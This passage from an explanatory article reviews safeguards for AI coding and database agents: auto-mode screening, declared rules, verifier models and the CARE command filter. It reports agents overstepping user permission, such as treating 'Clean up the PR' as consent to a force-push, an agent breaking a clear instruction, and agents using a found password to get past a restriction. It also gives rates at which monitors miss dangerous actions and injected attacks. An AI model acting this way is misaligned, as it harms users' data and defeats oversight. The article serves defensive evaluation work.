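| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes further than the user allowed. The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also clears some dangerous commands that the fast stage caught. The 17% is about 9 of the 52 actions, and with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

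In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. One user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the model treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the project's history. Beno's instructions avoid this error by not asking whether the user consented, but as a result his engine also stops deletions that the user wants.

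An outside test gave much worse results, according to *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary on besthub.dev. It reports that 81% of dangerous actions were missed and 19.8% of harmless ones were blocked. The test covered 253 actions in scenarios that varied how specific the request was.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compared auto mode with human reviewers. In the study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and at some point in each session a plainly dangerous command replaced the one in an approval prompt. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands shown early in a session but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than they would be at work, because none of their own data was at risk.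 Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on a tired reviewer as a second check, since the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

Anthropic also commissioned an evaluation of prompt injection, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the screen itself works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without any safeguards. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a more demanding test by inserting synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

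Anthropic now treats exfiltration as something auto mode should never approve, even if the user asks for it. This removes user consent as a factor where mistakes are hardest to undo, but the model still has to recognise the exfiltration. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves.

### Telling the agent the rules beforehand

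A simpler measure is to give the agent the rules before it writes anything. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (Ye, 2026) tested agents based on four models on questions about a payments database. In half of the runs, the agent's instructions listed the tables it could read and eleven operations it must not use, including DELETE, DROP and CREATE, and a validator in its tools enforced the same list. The other runs had neither the instructions nor the validator.

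Without the rules, agents submitted 166 statements that would have changed the database, in 26 of about 3,200 runs. With the rules, they submitted none for the validator to reject, so they must have avoided writes before reaching it.

Few of the 166 statements were attempts at destruction. One model, GLM, submitted 119 of them to store intermediate results in temporary tables. However, two runs permanently altered the database. In one, a temporary table disappeared because the tool opened a new connection for each call, and the agent created a permanent table instead. Datadog's patch for the PostgreSQL server also uses new connections, so a fix for one vulnerability can lead an agent to make a different kind of write.

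The comparison can't isolate the effect of the written rules, because the agents that received them also had different tools. The rules were also easy to follow, since every question could be answered without changing any data. But Lemkin's agent broke a clear instruction, and some agents in Kaya and colleagues' study used a password they had found to get past a restriction. Declared rules are worth having because they take almost no effort to add and prevent wasted attempts, but Ye's experiment doesn't show whether an agent with a reason to break them would follow them. Ye separately checked that the validator refuses each type of write.

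### A second model as verifier

Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, tested whether a second model can enforce permissions on tables and columns. They added four user roles to each database in two collections of questions, Spider and BIRD. In the simpler design, one model received the question and the user's permissions, and either wrote the SQL or refused. In the other, one model wrote the SQL without regard to permissions, and a verifier listed the tables and columns in the query and decided whether the user could run it. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, by now an old model:

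| Data and design | Forbidden requests refused | Refusals that were correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, one model | 70.8% | 91.2% | 0.797 |
| Spider, with verifier | 86.2% | 89.3% | 0.877 |
| BIRD, one model | 76.2% | 64.9% | 0.701 |
| BIRD, with verifier | 94.7% | 77.5% | 0.852 |

The verifier helped on both collections, but it still let through about 14% of forbidden requests on Spider and 5% on BIRD. On BIRD, nearly a quarter of its refusals were wrong, and its F1 fell from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones.

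Longer rules improved the results in Beno's study, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. His additions clarified what a vague rule meant. A list of permitted columns is already exact, so lengthening it only gives the model more entries to compare. All four of the models that Klisura and colleagues tried as verifiers also scored lower when given worked examples.

A model is the wrong tool for this check. The researchers produced the correct answers with a fixed program that compared each query's tables and columns with the role's permissions. An operator can do the same with a parser, or grant the permissions in the database and let the engine enforce them. A model is more useful for questions that have no exact test, such as whether an unfamiliar shell command deletes files or whether an instruction to "clean up" covers a customer's orders.

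*CARE* (2026) screens shell commands by rewriting each one in a standard form, applying fixed checks to its structure and file paths, and consulting a language model only if those checks leave the result unclear. Its average delay was 2.32 milliseconds, against a typical 120 for Jev, and it wrongly flagged 0.91% of harmless commands. The test set is described as "balanced", which suggests that half the commands were harmful. If so, CARE's F1 score of 85.64% implies that it caught only about 76% of them. In a design like this, a harmful command that the fixed checks clear by mistake never reaches the model.
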